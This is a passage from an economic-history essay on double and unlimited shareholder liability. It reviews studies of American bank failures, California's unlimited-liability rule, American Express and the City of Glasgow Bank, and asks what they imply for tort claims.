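Suppose that a bank owes depositors 100, has assets worth 105, and has stock with a par value of 10. If it closes today, the owners receive 5. If it stays open, its assets are equally likely to become worth 115 or 85. Under single liability, staying open is worth 7.5 to the owners, because they have an even chance of getting 15 and otherwise get nothing. They therefore keep the bank open, even though this lowers the average value of the assets from 105 to 100 and gives depositors an even chance of losing 15. Under double liability, the owners must also pay 10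 in the bad outcome. Staying open is then worth only 2.5 to them, so they close the bank and the depositors lose nothing. Owners who could pay less than half of the assessment would still keep the bank open, because doing so is worth more than 5 to them.

This plausibly explains some closures, but the total of 5,907 includes banks that closed for other reasons. The owners of two-thirds of a national bank's stock could vote to liquidate it at any time. Bolles's *The Closing Of Banks*, a chapter of an old banking textbook, describes banks that had little business left, or whose officers had grown old and could not find suitable successors. These banks might have closed under any liability rule.

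Other banks closed in law but their business continued. In the 1939 annual report, the Comptroller of the Currency (1940) listed the year's liquidated banks with their successors, if any. A bank that switched from a national to a state charter could appear in the count although its customers noticed little change. So could a bank that sold its business to a competitor, particularly before an act of November 1918 provided for consolidations between national banks. National charters also ran for limited terms until 1927, so the end of a term may have prompted some owners to liquidate and reorganize. A count of closures motivated by fear of assessment would have to exclude all these cases, which is impossible from the total alone.

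A voluntary closing did not guarantee that depositors got their money either. In *Garber v. Crews et al* (1945), a bank had closed voluntarily but was already insolvent, and the U.S. Supreme Court still held a recent seller of its shares liable under the sixty-day rule. *Directors Liabilities Continued*, a chapter of an old book on the comptroller's office, says creditors frequently complained that banks in liquidation were mismanaging their affairs. A creditor who won a court judgment against such a bank and remained unpaid for thirty days could ask the comptroller to appoint a receiver, who could then pursue the shareholders. Shareholders who voted to close a bank could therefore still be assessed if its debts were not paid.

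*Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) provides more direct evidence on owners' motives. It compares closures of California's state banks, which were under unlimited liability, with closures of national banks during and after the Panic of 1893. To estimate how much of their own money managers stood to lose, the researchers linked the California banks' presidents to census records and took national bank managers' shareholdings from examination reports.

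At the California banks, the usual measures of financial health predicted which banks would be forced to close but not which would close voluntarily. Voluntary closures depended on how much liability the managers bore, how wealthy they were and how risky the local economy was, as one would expect if managers closed banks early to protect their own property. At the national banks, voluntary and forced closures looked more alike, and managers' personal exposure mattered less.

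The study therefore supports Macey and Miller's explanation, but more clearly for unlimited liability than for double liability, which they were writing about. Evidence from a single panic cannot establish why national banks closed over seven decades, but it is a reason to doubt that most of the 5,907 liquidations were attempts to avoid an assessment. Anderson and colleagues also found that extended liability made lending contract more sharply in downturns, so the early closures that protected depositors may have harmed borrowers.

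### Deterrence and the banks that never failed

Hendrickson considers Macey and Miller's figure for depositors' losses better evidence of success than the collection rate. These losses were 0.044 percent of total liabilities between 1865 and 1934, and 0.072 percent even from 1930 to 1934. The denominator must include the liabilities of banks that stayed open, since creditors of the failed national banks lost 37 percent of their proved claims. The loss rate is low mainly because most banks did not fail in most years.

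Fear of assessment may have helped to keep national banks open, but they also had to meet minimum capital and reserve requirements, submit to federal examination and limit their loans to any one borrower. All of them had double liability throughout the period, so their low losses cannot be compared with those of national banks without it.

The receivers' accounts also omit the owners on whom the rule probably had the most effect. Owners with a fortune to lose may have made safer loans or closed their banks early, and so never received a demand from a receiver. If so, the banks that went into receivership belonged disproportionately to people who had less to lose or had not seen the trouble coming. The collection rate of 52 percent would then understate what bank shareholders in general could have paid, and a rule that deterred wealthy owners more effectively could have produced a lower rate.

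## Comparisons of banks: did double liability reduce risk and failure?

Economists have tested whether double liability made bank failure less likely by comparing banks whose shareholders were liable for different amounts. Their results conflict, partly because theory predicts two opposite effects. Shareholders who can lose more should take fewer risks. But depositors who expect shareholders to repay some of their losses have less reason to watch the bank, which lets it take more risks.

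### Why the effect could go either way

In their 2018 paper on New York and New Jersey, Anderson and colleagues model both effects. A bank chooses between sound loans and risky ones, which pay more when they succeed but return less on average. Suppose the bank has capital of 10 and deposits of 100, on which it promises 4 percent interest. Sound loans earn 8 percent but turn out worthless 2 percent of the time. Risky loans earn 10 percent but turn out worthless 12 percent of the time.

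After paying depositors 104, the owners keep 14.8 if sound loans succeed and 17 if risky loans succeed. Counting failures, they receive an average of 14.50 from sound loans and 14.96 from risky loans. Under single liability they therefore choose the risky loans, although this lowers the average value of the bank's assets from 116 to 106. Under double liability, the owners must pay another 10 if the bank fails. This reduces their average payoff to 14.30 from sound loans and 13.76 from risky loans, so they choose the sound loans.

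Depositors in the model hear imperfect news about the loans and decide whether to withdraw their money. The threat of withdrawals restrains the owners, because a bank that has to sell its loans early gets less for them. Double liability weakens this threat. Without assessments, creditors of failed national banks would have recovered about 53 cents on the dollar. At that rate, a depositor who is promised 4 percent interest should withdraw once the chance of failure exceeds 7.8 percent. With assessments, creditors recovered 63 cents, which raises the threshold to 9.8 percent. If depositors heard a rumor that the risk was 9 percent, they would run on a bank without double liability but not on a bank with it, so owners with double liability have less to fear from making risky loans. In the model, the net effect can go either way, depending on how well informed depositors are and how much the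 owners stand to lose.

Aldunate and colleagues explain that double liability could also raise or lower a bank's leverage, meaning how much it borrows relative to its owners' capital. Owners who face an assessment might have the bank borrow less because failure would cost them more. They might instead have it borrow more because depositors who feel safer accept lower interest.

Double liability might also discourage rich investors from owning bank shares, since they have more to lose from an assessment than people who could never pay it. Shares might then pass to people with little property, whom the liability could not deter. As governor of New York, Martin Van Buren warned about the "low character" of shareholders under double liability. Aldunate and colleagues report that studies of early American and Irish banks do not support this fear. Bodenhorn found that double liability was associated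 with more concentrated ownership. He reasons that creditors could rely on the liability only if they knew what the shareholders were worth, which was easier when there were few of them.

Kane and Wilson asked more broadly whether double liability was the arrangement that best suited shareholders and creditors. They compared shareholders who had the extra liability with others who did not. They concluded that bargaining between shareholders and creditors could explain both why the rule lasted so long and why it disappeared in the 1930s. This does not show that double liability reduced bank failures, since a rule may suit both groups without doing so.

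### Eight matched pairs of states

Aldunate and colleagues tested directly whether double liability prevented bank failures during the Depression. For each of the nine states that had single liability for state banks in 1928, they looked for a similar neighboring state with double liability. The two states had to be in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded differently to the crisis. Their national banks also had to have failed at similar rates, as a sign that their economies had suffered similar shocks. They left out areas with fewer than 50 state banks and states that had tried deposit insurance, and they split states that lay in two districts.

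This left six single-liability states in eight pairs, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Missouri with Kentucky. Small banks failed much more often than large ones, so the researchers kept only banks with counterparts of similar size across the border. The sample has 4,222 entries but fewer separate banks, because Georgia and part of Kentucky each belong to two pairs. The study by Aldunate and colleagues was still a working paper in mid-2026, five years after its release.

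The researchers counted a bank as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, sold itself to another bank, or had to raise new capital after losses. A sale was usually a sign of trouble, since in 84 percent of these deals the combined bank wrote off some of the two banks' paid-in capital. The results in the table give each pair equal weight. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the liability rule had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

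| Outcome by February 1933 | Rate under double liability | Difference under single liability | Relative difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distress | 28.6% | +8.4 points | +29% | 0.030 |
| Permanent suspension | 15.5% | +3.1 points | +20% | 0.331 |
| Acquisition by another bank | 8.5% | +5.9 points | +69% | 0.101 |
| Permanent suspension or acquisition | 24.0% | +9.0 points | +38% | 0.042 |
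| Temporary suspension | 3.3% | −0.9 points | −27% | 0.448 |
| New capital after losses | 2.1% | +0.7 points | +33% | 0.547 |

Single-liability banks had more distress in all eight pairs of states. The gap ranged from 1.8 percentage points between Tennessee and Kentucky to 14.9 between Missouri and Kentucky. The separate figures for suspensions and acquisitions are much less certain than the combined figure. The sample includes thousands of banks but only twelve states, and all state banks within a state had the same liability rule, so a few unusual states could strongly influence the result.

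National banks offer a further check, because they had double liability everywhere. If single-liability states had worse economies, their national banks should also have done worse. A second sample, with 5,633 entries, added national banks and kept fewer state banks. In this sample, national banks in single-liability states had 2.7 points less distress than those across the border, while state banks had 7.3 points more. Subtracting one difference from the other gives an estimated effect of 10 points. This estimate is larger than the first but less precise, with a p-value of 0.105.

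Aldunate and colleagues also looked for other explanations:

- **Regulation.** States with single liability did not have consistently weaker rules or supervisors. Controlling for five regulatory differences at once reduced the gap from 8.4 to 6.3 points, although five controls are a lot for twelve states.
- **Choice of charter.** Owners of risky banks might have chosen state charters to avoid double liability. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only banks with too little capital for a national charter, and the gap was at least as large. Only four of the eight pairs had enough such banks.
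- **Big cities.** Without banks in the major financial centers, the gap grew to 10.3 points.

Aldunate and colleagues cite research showing that states with a history of financial instability were more likely to adopt double liability. If those states remained more fragile, the comparison would understate the benefit of the rule.

### Why payment after failure matters

When regulators make owners put more capital into a bank, failures may decline both because the owners have more to lose and because the bank can absorb larger losses before it becomes insolvent. Double liability does not provide that cushion, because shareholders are assessed only after the bank has failed. If banks with double liability failed less often, someone must have behaved differently beforehand. Aldunate and colleagues therefore treat their result as measuring the effect of incentives alone.

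Double liability could have changed the behavior of depositors as well as owners, and calmer depositors might have kept a weak bank open. The researchers checked this against the causes of suspension recorded on Federal Reserve forms. Overdue loans contributed most to the extra suspensions under single liability, followed by heavy withdrawals, which contributed only about 30 percent as much. Acquisitions, where the gap was largest, are unlikely to follow a run, because a run usually closes a bank before anyone can arrange a sale. These findings suggest that bad loans explain most of the difference, although the recorded cause of a failure may not show how withdrawals and bad loans made each other worse.

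In 1928, before the crisis, the two groups had almost the same leverage, and their holdings of cash relative to deposits did not differ significantly. Aldunate and colleagues infer that single-liability banks took risks that did not appear in their published accounts. The banks' owners may have made worse loans during the 1920s, or gambled more after the first losses in the hope of recovering. These explanations cannot be distinguished using the accounts, because in several states the accounts combined all loans and securities in one figure.

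Double liability also raised the amount owners could lose without doubling it. Shareholders could be assessed only for an amount equal to their paid-in capital, which made up about half of the average bank's equity. The rest was surplus. Owners with equity of 100 could therefore lose up to 150 under double liability, or about 125 if receivers collected half of the assessment. This increase of a quarter to a half was associated with a distress rate 23 percent lower than under single liability. The increase mattered more as a bank weakened. Once losses had reduced equity to 10, owners could still lose up to 60 under double liability, compared with 10 under single liability.

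### New York and New Jersey

Anderson and colleagues took a narrower sample to compare banks under the same regulations. They studied 302 banks in New York and northern New Jersey from the end of 1925 to the end of 1932. All belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so the national and state banks had the same capital and reserve requirements. The researchers excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo, where banks were larger and did a different kind of business.

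Only the 58 New Jersey banks with state charters had single liability. A direct comparison with New Jersey's national banks would mix the effect of liability with any other effect of the charter. The estimate is therefore the gap between state and national banks in New Jersey minus the same gap in New York, where both types had double liability. This isolates the effect of liability if a state charter otherwise had the same effect in both states.

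Before the Depression, they found no significant difference between single- and double-liability banks in how much cash or capital they held relative to their assets. Most of their estimates suggested that single-liability banks held slightly more of both, and the estimates are precise enough to make it unlikely that these banks held much less. At the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval, single-liability banks' cash ratios would have been lower by a fifth of the normal variation between banks, and their capital ratios by an eighth.

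This result agrees with what Aldunate and colleagues found for 1928. Anderson and colleagues take it as evidence that double liability did little to restrain risk, perhaps because depositors watched their banks less closely. Aldunate and colleagues instead conclude from later failures that the important risks were hidden in the loans. Cash and capital are a limited measure of owners' caution, especially among banks that had to meet the same minimum requirements for both.

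The two studies overlap in the part of New Jersey that belonged to the New York Federal Reserve district. There, Aldunate and colleagues found that distress was 5 points higher among single-liability banks than among their New York counterparts. This was one of the smaller gaps among the eight pairs and was not statistically significant on its own. Anderson and colleagues may therefore have studied a place where the effect on risk was unusually weak, or too small to detect with 58 single-liability banks.

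### Two readings of the deposit outflows

Anderson and colleagues did find a clear difference between banks during the Depression. In an average half-year, deposits at single-liability banks shrank by 2.75 percentage points more than expected from the comparison with other banks. This was a large effect, since the median change across all the banks was a decline of 2.79 percent. Single-liability banks were also about 8 percentage points more likely to lose deposits in any half-year. Neither difference existed before the Depression.

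The researchers conclude that depositors at single-liability banks reacted more strongly to bad news because they had less protection. They compared banks with similar cash, capital, size and age, so that differences in visible strength would not explain the result. They also considered whether the single-liability banks had lost depositors by offering low interest rates, but these banks paid more. Between 1929 and 1931, the average maximum rate fell from 2.54 to 1.50 percent at New Jersey's national banks, but only from 3.99 to 3.49 percent at its single-liability state member banks.

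Depositors may have demanded the higher rates as compensation for single liability. However, the researchers collected interest rates only in New Jersey, where every state bank had single liability and every national bank had double liability. Without New York's rates for comparison, they could not separate the effect of liability from other effects of a bank's charter.

Aldunate and colleagues instead argue that depositors left single-liability banks because those banks were in worse condition. In their sample, surviving single-liability banks lost about 4.5 percentage points more of their deposits over four years than surviving double-liability banks did, but the difference was not statistically significant. If single-liability owners had made worse loans, their depositors might have withdrawn more money even if they watched their banks no more closely than other depositors did. Outflow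 statistics also leave out what happens to deposits after a bank closes.

Controlling for cash and capital cannot settle this dispute, because the matched pairs suggest that banks with similar accounts could have loans of very different quality, and local depositors may have known which borrowers were in trouble. But the failure data do not show that depositors in the two groups were equally watchful. Double liability may have made owners more careful and depositors less so, with the first effect larger in most of the eight pairs. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need banks that were equally sound but had different liability rules, or a change in owners' liability that depositors did not notice.

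### New England bankers and their marriages

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2019) studied New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s. All of the banks had double liability, but new marital property laws protected some of the family wealth of bankers who had married recently. Two banks could therefore have the same charter and formal liability while one bank's manager had less family wealth at risk.

Aldunate and colleagues report that banks whose managers had less personal liability made riskier loans, had higher leverage, and lost more capital after the Panic of 1873. Koudijs, one of their co-authors, also worked on the study they describe. The results support the prediction that owners with more at stake take less risk, and they include direct evidence about lending, which the Depression studies lack.

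Anderson and colleagues suggest that the New England result differs from their own because of what depositors knew. Depositors could easily tell a national bank from a state bank, because national banks had to include "National" in their names, but they might not have known when a bank's president had married or what this meant for his creditors. If they didn't know, they did not watch these banks any more closely, and the New England study measures only the effect on bankers. Some depositors in small towns probably did know, but any extra vigilance would have made the banks safer, so the effect on the bankers themselves would be larger than the study's estimate.

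The managers in New England also decided which loans to make. Aldunate and colleagues suspect the same explanation applies to their own result, since bank managers and directors in the 1920s usually owned a lot of stock. If so, double liability worked mainly by putting decision-makers' own property at risk, and the liability of passive shareholders may have contributed little.

### Share prices as a measure of risk

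Some researchers have measured risk by the volatility of a bank's share price, or of the value of its assets as inferred from that price. The finance scholar Benjamin Esty, whose 1998 analysis Bodenhorn summarizes, treated a share with extra liability as a kind of option. When a bank with assets worth *A* and debts of *D* closes, shareholders receive *A − D* if this is positive. If it is negative, they must pay the shortfall, up to a maximum assessment of *L*. Their payoff is therefore the larger of *A − D* and *−L*.

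Under single liability, *L* is zero, which makes volatile assets attractive to shareholders. A larger *L* makes shareholders bear more of the losses, so volatility becomes less valuable to them. If *L* were large enough to cover any shortfall, and shareholders could pay it, they would receive all the gains and bear all the losses, and could no longer profit by shifting risk to creditors.

Esty compared 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early twentieth century. Missouri had single liability and California had unlimited liability. Aldunate and colleagues report that, in Esty's study, banks with limited liability had more volatile assets and shares. But in a 2004 study of about 40 publicly traded banks in New York City between 1929 and 1933, Calomiris and Wilson found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets.

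The New York result fits the model of Anderson and colleagues, in which better-informed depositors impose stronger discipline, because large depositors in a financial center were probably well informed. It also fits Kane and Wilson's view that double liability worked poorly at large banks with many shareholders. But Calomiris and Wilson's sample is small and covers a severe crisis, when a few banks could have strongly affected the averages.

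### What leverage can and cannot measure

Leverage is easier to measure than loan quality, so many studies use it as a sign of risk. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) examined how liability affected banks before the reforms of the 1930s. According to Anderson and colleagues, Mitchener and Richardson found that banks in states with extended liability held more capital and more liquid assets.

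Bodenhorn, by contrast, found that leverage at pre-Civil War banks in New York and Rhode Island rose by about 25 percentage points after their shareholders became more heavily liable. He compared these banks before and after the change, using other banks as a control. He did not conclude that the change made banks riskier, because the shareholders' promise to pay was a form of capital that did not appear in the accounts.

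His reasoning implies that creditors treat a bank with capital *K* as if it had capital of *K(1 + ρα)*, where *ρ* is the probability that shareholders face an assessment and *α* is the fraction they would pay. Suppose that a bank has capital of 100 and assets of 300, and that creditors value each dollar of shareholders' liability at 25 cents. Its effective capital is then 125, so it can expand its assets to 375 and creditors will consider it just as safe. Measured leverage rises from 3 to 3.75, but effective leverage is still 3.

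Studies of other countries also found no reduction in leverage from greater shareholder liability. Bodenhorn cites Evans and Quigley, who found in 1995 that Scottish banks with unlimited liability held 2 to 2.5 percentage points less capital relative to deposits than those with limited liability. Aldunate and colleagues place Grodecka and Kotidis's 2016 study of double liability in Canada's branch banking system among the papers in which limited liability either had no effect on leverage or reduced it.

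*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001), an influential American study, compared state banks with and without double liability. Summaries of the study disagree about its finding on leverage. According to both Aldunate and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues, Grossman found that banks with double liability held more capital, and so had lower leverage. According to a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling, he found that they had higher leverage.

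The two accounts probably refer to different tests. Bodenhorn describes Grossman's comparison of Mississippi, which adopted double liability in 1914, with Alabama, which did not. Capital ratios at Mississippi's banks fell after the change, so their leverage rose. This result is hard to interpret because the state introduced deposit insurance and new bank regulations at the same time. The other summaries seem to refer to Grossman's comparison across many states. In his abstract, Grossman concludes that double liability reduced risk-taking, but he does not mention leverage.

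A comparison of British banks depends less on leverage. In *Liability and excessive risk taking*, Grossman and Imai studied banks between 1878 and 1912 whose shareholders had paid only part of the nominal price of their shares. Managers could demand the rest, the uncalled capital, at any time. At banks whose uncalled capital equaled their paid-in capital, loans were a smaller share of assets, by 16 percentage points, than at banks with no uncalled capital. The effect was stronger at banks with less capital, where owners had more reason to gamble. Liability had no clear effect on the volatility of share prices.

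These British banks chose how much capital to leave uncalled, so cautious banks may have chosen both more liability and fewer loans. Their managers could also call for the money while the bank was still open, so uncalled capital could help to keep a bank solvent, unlike an assessment after failure.

### Which disagreements remain

Aldunate and colleagues report that three earlier studies of bank failures gave mixed results. Grossman used state-level data from 1892 to 1930 and found more failures under single liability in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930. Mitchener (2005) used county-level data from 1929 to 1933 and found no significant relationship between liability and suspensions. Goodspeed (2019) studied banks before 1863 and found that single-liability banks were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837, with no significant difference in years without a crisis.

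The table lists these studies with the others. Its last column shows how banks with more shareholder or manager liability compared with banks with less.

| Study | Period and place | Comparison | Outcome | Result with more liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodspeed | Panic of 1837, United States | Single and double liability | Failure | Lower |
| Bodenhorn | Before the Civil War, New York and Rhode Island | Before and after a change in the rule | Leverage | Higher |
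| Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran | 1860s and 1870s, New England | Managers with more and less personal liability | Loan risk, leverage and capital losses | Lower |
| Grossman and Imai | 1878–1912, Britain | More and less uncalled capital | Loans as a share of assets | Lower |
| Grossman | 1892–1930, United States | State averages | Failure | Lower in normal times, higher in crises |
| Esty | Early 1900s, three states | 84 traded banks | Volatility | Lower |
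| Mitchener and Richardson | Before the 1930s reforms, United States | States with different rules | Leverage | Lower |
| Grodecka and Kotidis | Canada | Double and limited liability | Leverage | Unchanged or higher |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1925–1929, New York and New Jersey | State and national banks | Cash and capital | No clear difference |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1929–1932, New York and New Jersey | State and national banks | Deposit outflows | Lower |
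| Calomiris and Wilson | 1929–1933, New York City | About 40 traded banks | Asset volatility | Higher |
| Mitchener | 1929–1933, United States | Counties | Suspension | No clear difference |
| Aldunate and colleagues | 1929–1933, twelve states | Matched neighboring states | Distress | Lower |

Differences in method explain several of these conflicts. Mitchener's result is compatible with the matched pairs, which also showed no significant difference in suspensions alone. The difference became clear only when Aldunate and colleagues also counted banks that had sold themselves to a competitor. Higher leverage is also compatible with a lower failure rate if creditors lent more because they trusted the owners to pay.

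Grossman's finding that banks with double liability did worse in crises is harder to explain. The early banking panics of the Depression were concentrated in particular regions. If those regions had double liability, state averages would make the rule look harmful. Aldunate and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing neighbors whose national banks had failed at similar rates. They also followed the banks until 1933, while Grossman's data end in 1930, so their result is the better guide to the Depression. Grossman and Imai suggest that extended liability may help little in a severe crisis. This could explain why the benefit disappeared in 1930, but not why banks with double liability did worse.

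Esty's study and Calomiris and Wilson's study measured the same thing and got opposite results. The difference may reflect the size of the banks, how much their depositors knew, or the effects of the crisis, but neither study can establish which. Researchers still disagree about how much of the Depression's deposit outflows came from closer monitoring and how much from worse loans.

It is also unclear when the owners of single-liability banks took their extra risks. They may have made worse loans throughout the 1920s, which would mean that double liability restrained owners even while their banks were healthy. But if they gambled only after the first losses, double liability restrained owners mainly when their own investment was nearly gone. The bank evidence would then be less relevant to torts, because a company can cause a disaster while it is still healthy.

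## Share markets and hazardous industries: how investors and firms respond to liability

Defenders of limited liability have often claimed that large companies need it to raise money from the public. A buyer who could owe more than the price of a share would have to study each company closely, and perhaps the wealth of its other shareholders. Economists can test this claim because a few large companies, and every company in California, operated without limited liability after active share markets had developed.

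### California's unlimited rule, 1849 to 1931

California's constitution of 1849 made shareholders liable pro rata for all their company's debts. The constitution of 1879 kept this rule, and the statute implementing it covered "debts and liabilities" with no exception for torts. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2003) treated the end of this rule as a natural experiment.

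The rule was milder than it sounds because, as Weinstein explains, creditors could waive their claims against shareholders by contract, and shareholders were liable for a debt only for three years after the company took it on. A creditor could sue shareholders without first suing the company, but had to win a separate judgment against each one. Each shareholder could also dispute whether the company owed the money, whereas shareholders of a failed national bank could argue only that they did not own the shares. Weinstein found no appellate case in which a creditor tried to collect from the shareholders of a publicly traded California company.

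Incorporating in another state did little to avoid this liability, because California applied the same rule to any business that outside companies did in California. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in 1901 and again in 1914, in a case involving a New York resident who held shares in a New York corporation. Shareholders of California companies were liable wherever the company did business.

The state abandoned the rule in stages. In November 1928 voters approved an amendment that let the legislature grant limited liability to companies whose names ended in "Limited" or "Ltd." From August 1929, any existing company except a bank or an insurer could obtain limited liability by changing its name. Voters approved a second amendment in November 1930, and a new corporate code made limited liability the general rule in August 1931.

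If investors valued limited liability, California shares should have gained on other shares in the months when the state became more likely to adopt it. Weinstein compared six California utilities and oil companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange with eight similar companies from elsewhere. In the twelve months when legislators or voters took a significant step, the California shares returned 0.2 percentage points a month more than expected, too little to distinguish from chance. They did significantly better in January 1929, when senators introduced several of the bills, but daily prices show that the utilities made their gain in the last three days of that month, at least ten days after the bills appeared. A larger sample of smaller companies did not show a gain either, though many of their shares traded so rarely that the prices are poor evidence.

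Companies were also slow to take up the offer. Only one of the six, Southern California Edison, added "Limited" to its name. In the first year of the new law, the number of companies across the state changing their names for any reason fell by more than 15 percent, while new incorporations rose by about 2 percent. The California Bankers Association took no position on the change for ordinary companies, but it asked for double liability at state banks so that their shareholders would still bear some liability. Weinstein (2005), in *Limited Liability in California 1928–31*, concluded that the people who wanted the reform were mainly corporate lawyers.

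Bargeron and Lehn found larger effects in a 2012 draft of *Limited liability and share transferability* (2017). While California had unlimited liability, investors traded shares in companies from other states more than five times as actively as shares in California companies. In the crash of October 1929, California shares lost 12 percent after adjustment for the market, compared with 3 percent for the other companies. Bargeron and Lehn infer that investors thought shareholders' personal property was at risk. They also found that California companies had less risky assets than comparable companies elsewhere, as one would expect if owners with more to lose were more careful.

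These results are compatible with unchanged share prices from 1929 to 1931. Unlimited liability makes shareholders bear more of a company's losses, so their shares should fall further in a crash, but if lenders charge less in return, the shares need not be worth less on average. The difference in trading is harder to reconcile with Weinstein's result, since investors usually pay more for shares they can sell easily. Weinstein studied only six companies, however, and could have missed a modest gain. The difference in trading may also have had other causes, such as the small size of many California companies. Together, the two studies make it likely that unlimited liability hampered trading in California shares, but they give little reason to think it kept the state's companies from raising money. California's economy grew quickly under the old rule, and by 1930 Los Angeles was the country's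 fifth-largest city.

### American Express, 1850 to 1965

American Express was probably the last large American company whose publicly traded shares carried unlimited liability. It began around 1850 as a joint stock company, an unincorporated business with tradable shares, and its shareholders had pro rata liability for its debts until it became a corporation in 1965. In *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability* (1995), the economist Peter Grossman (not Richard Grossman, who wrote the bank studies) studied how its shares traded in the 1950s. He found that they traded regularly among a diverse group of holders and that the market did not treat them as especially risky.

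Professional investors were among those holders. Weinstein, who also studied the company, cites a newspaper report that 25 investment companies owned 6.3 percent of the shares in October 1963. Their managers must have known about the liability and evidently thought it was unlikely to cost them anything.

An American Express subsidiary issued receipts certifying that a trader named Anthony DeAngelis was storing about 800 million pounds of vegetable oil in its tanks in New Jersey, and DeAngelis borrowed against them. The tanks held mostly water, and the receipts covered more oil than the Census Bureau had counted in the whole country. When DeAngelis's firm went bankrupt in November 1963, American Express shares fell from $60 to $30 within days. By the end of the year, newspapers were reporting possible claims of $150 million against American Express, which had a market value of about $162 million.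 Later estimates of the claims were higher.

American Express shareholders never had to pay an assessment. Even though the company had unlimited liability, it had put a risky business in a limited-liability subsidiary with capital of only $100,000, and it denied legal responsibility for the subsidiary's debts. It still offered to settle, partly to protect its name, and paid $60 million, or $32 million after tax. Most companies that harm strangers depend less on public trust than a financial company that sold traveler's checks did.

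When American Express incorporated in 1965, its shareholders gained limited liability for new debts but remained liable for any that arose from the oil fraud. Weinstein (2008), in *Don't Buy Shares without It*, found that the change had little effect on the company's value. As theory predicts, it did make the shares less risky, both in their sensitivity to the market and in their movements independent of it. The shares rose 2.5 percent more than expected on the day after the board approved the plan, but the company had not announced the decision, and other steps toward incorporation brought no consistent gain.

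The American Express study covers one company at one time, so it can't rule out a small benefit from limited liability. Incorporation also removed other handicaps. For example, New York law did not let joint stock companies merge with corporations, and some states made it hard for joint stock companies to sue. Even a clear rise in the share price would therefore have been weak evidence for the value of limited liability.

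### English companies and the City of Glasgow Bank

England became the leading industrial economy before Parliament offered limited liability to ordinary companies in 1855 and 1856. Canals and railways usually had limited liability already, because they needed an act of Parliament anyway. Most of the Manchester textile industry consisted of partnerships whose members had unlimited liability, and investors often traded shares in them. According to Carney, some joint stock companies had thousands of investors. Reformers mainly argued that new businesses had attracted too few investors under an 1844 act, which let companies register but left their members fully liable. Wealthy people in particular stayed away, because under joint and several liability they might have to pay everyone's share of the debts.

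Some of these companies had unlimited liability in name only. In the eighteenth century, many limited it through trusts, or through contracts in which creditors agreed to collect only from the company's assets. Insurers still wrote such terms into their policies in the 1850s. A market in these shares therefore shows only that investors would buy them when companies could limit the liability by agreement. People whom a company injured in the street had not agreed to such terms, but their claims were too small to threaten a large company.

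The failure of the City of Glasgow Bank in October 1878 shows how much unlimited liability could cost shareholders. Button, Knott and colleagues, in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*, describe how the bank had hidden its losses with false accounts. Four borrowers, some with close ties to its directors, had received three-quarters of its loans. The bank had reported equity of about £1.5 million, but accountants found that its debts exceeded its assets by £5.2 million, and the shareholders had to cover the shortfall.

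The liquidators demanded £500 per share in November 1878. Only a third of the shareholders could pay this in full, so in April 1879 the liquidators demanded another £2,250 per share. The first demand was more than four times a teacher's annual earnings, and the two together came to more than 22 years of a teacher's earnings or about two years of a lawyer's. The shareholders who had paid the first demand in full eventually covered almost three-quarters of the shortfall, and depositors received everything they were owed. Under a pro rata rule, those shareholders would have owed only their own portions, and depositors would have lost whatever the other shareholders could not pay.

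The London School of Economics reports that the failure bankrupted most of the 1,800 shareholders. That fits the liquidators' experience, since about 1,200 people could not pay the first demand in full. Acheson and Turner (2008), in *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, also conclude that the vast majority went bankrupt. By 1882, the public had donated nearly £380,000 to a relief fund for the shareholders, about 7 percent of the shortfall.

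These investors got no warning from the share price of the City of Glasgow Bank, which had not fallen much before the bank closed, partly because the bank had been buying its own shares. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on share prices to discourage companies from running large risks, but prices could not do this while the managers were hiding the risk. Some bankers had distrusted the bank for years, but that information did not reach most shareholders.

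Unlimited liability also harmed the Caledonian Bank, which had taken £400 of City of Glasgow shares as security for a loan to a whisky distillery and had become their registered owner. The Caledonian's shareholders, who also had unlimited liability, began to sell their shares. The liquidators feared that poorer people would buy them and be unable to support the bank, so they made it stop trading. In the end the Caledonian owed only £11,000 on the City of Glasgow shares, but closing for several months cost it nearly £63,000 more.

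Acheson and Turner checked ownership records, trading data and share prices and found no support for the common belief that the disaster made investors throughout Britain dump their bank shares. The market for unlimited bank shares survived, but political opposition to them grew. *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform* (Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, 2024) traces the Companies Act of 1879 to public concern for the ruined shareholders. British banks then gave up unlimited liability, and the law required outside audits of their accounts. Like American double liability in the 1930s, unlimited liability protected depositors as promised but lost support because it so visibly ruined the shareholders who paid.

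### Why these markets reveal little about torts

Most claimants in these cases were lenders, suppliers, depositors and buyers of traveler's checks, who had all chosen to deal with the company. Even the victims of the vegetable oil fraud had chosen to lend against warehouse receipts. When limited liability makes a company's promises less reliable, such creditors can ask for better terms, and the owners then lose much of what they gained.

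Suppose that a company needs 100 to buy assets that are equally likely to become worth 150 or 50. It raises part of the money by promising to repay lenders 80. Suppose also that there is no interest, that everyone cares only about average outcomes, and that the owners can pay any debt.

| | Limited liability | Unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' result if the assets become worth 150 | 70 | 70 |
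| Owners' result if the assets become worth 50 | 0 | −30 |
| Owners' average result | 35 | 20 |
| Lenders' average receipt | 65 | 80 |
| Amount lenders will advance | 65 | 80 |
| Amount owners must invest | 35 | 20 |

The owners break even under either rule. Limited liability improves their average result by 15, but they have to invest 15 more because lenders advance less. Switching rules could benefit shareholders at the expense of lenders who had already set their terms, but only until those loans came due.

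If the claim for 80 belonged to people whom the company had poisoned, the owners would receive no loan in exchange. They would put up the whole 100 under either rule, and a switch to limited liability would move 15 from the victims to the owners. Share prices should then rise, but they did not in California. Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, takes this as proof that shareholders cannot push such costs onto tort victims.

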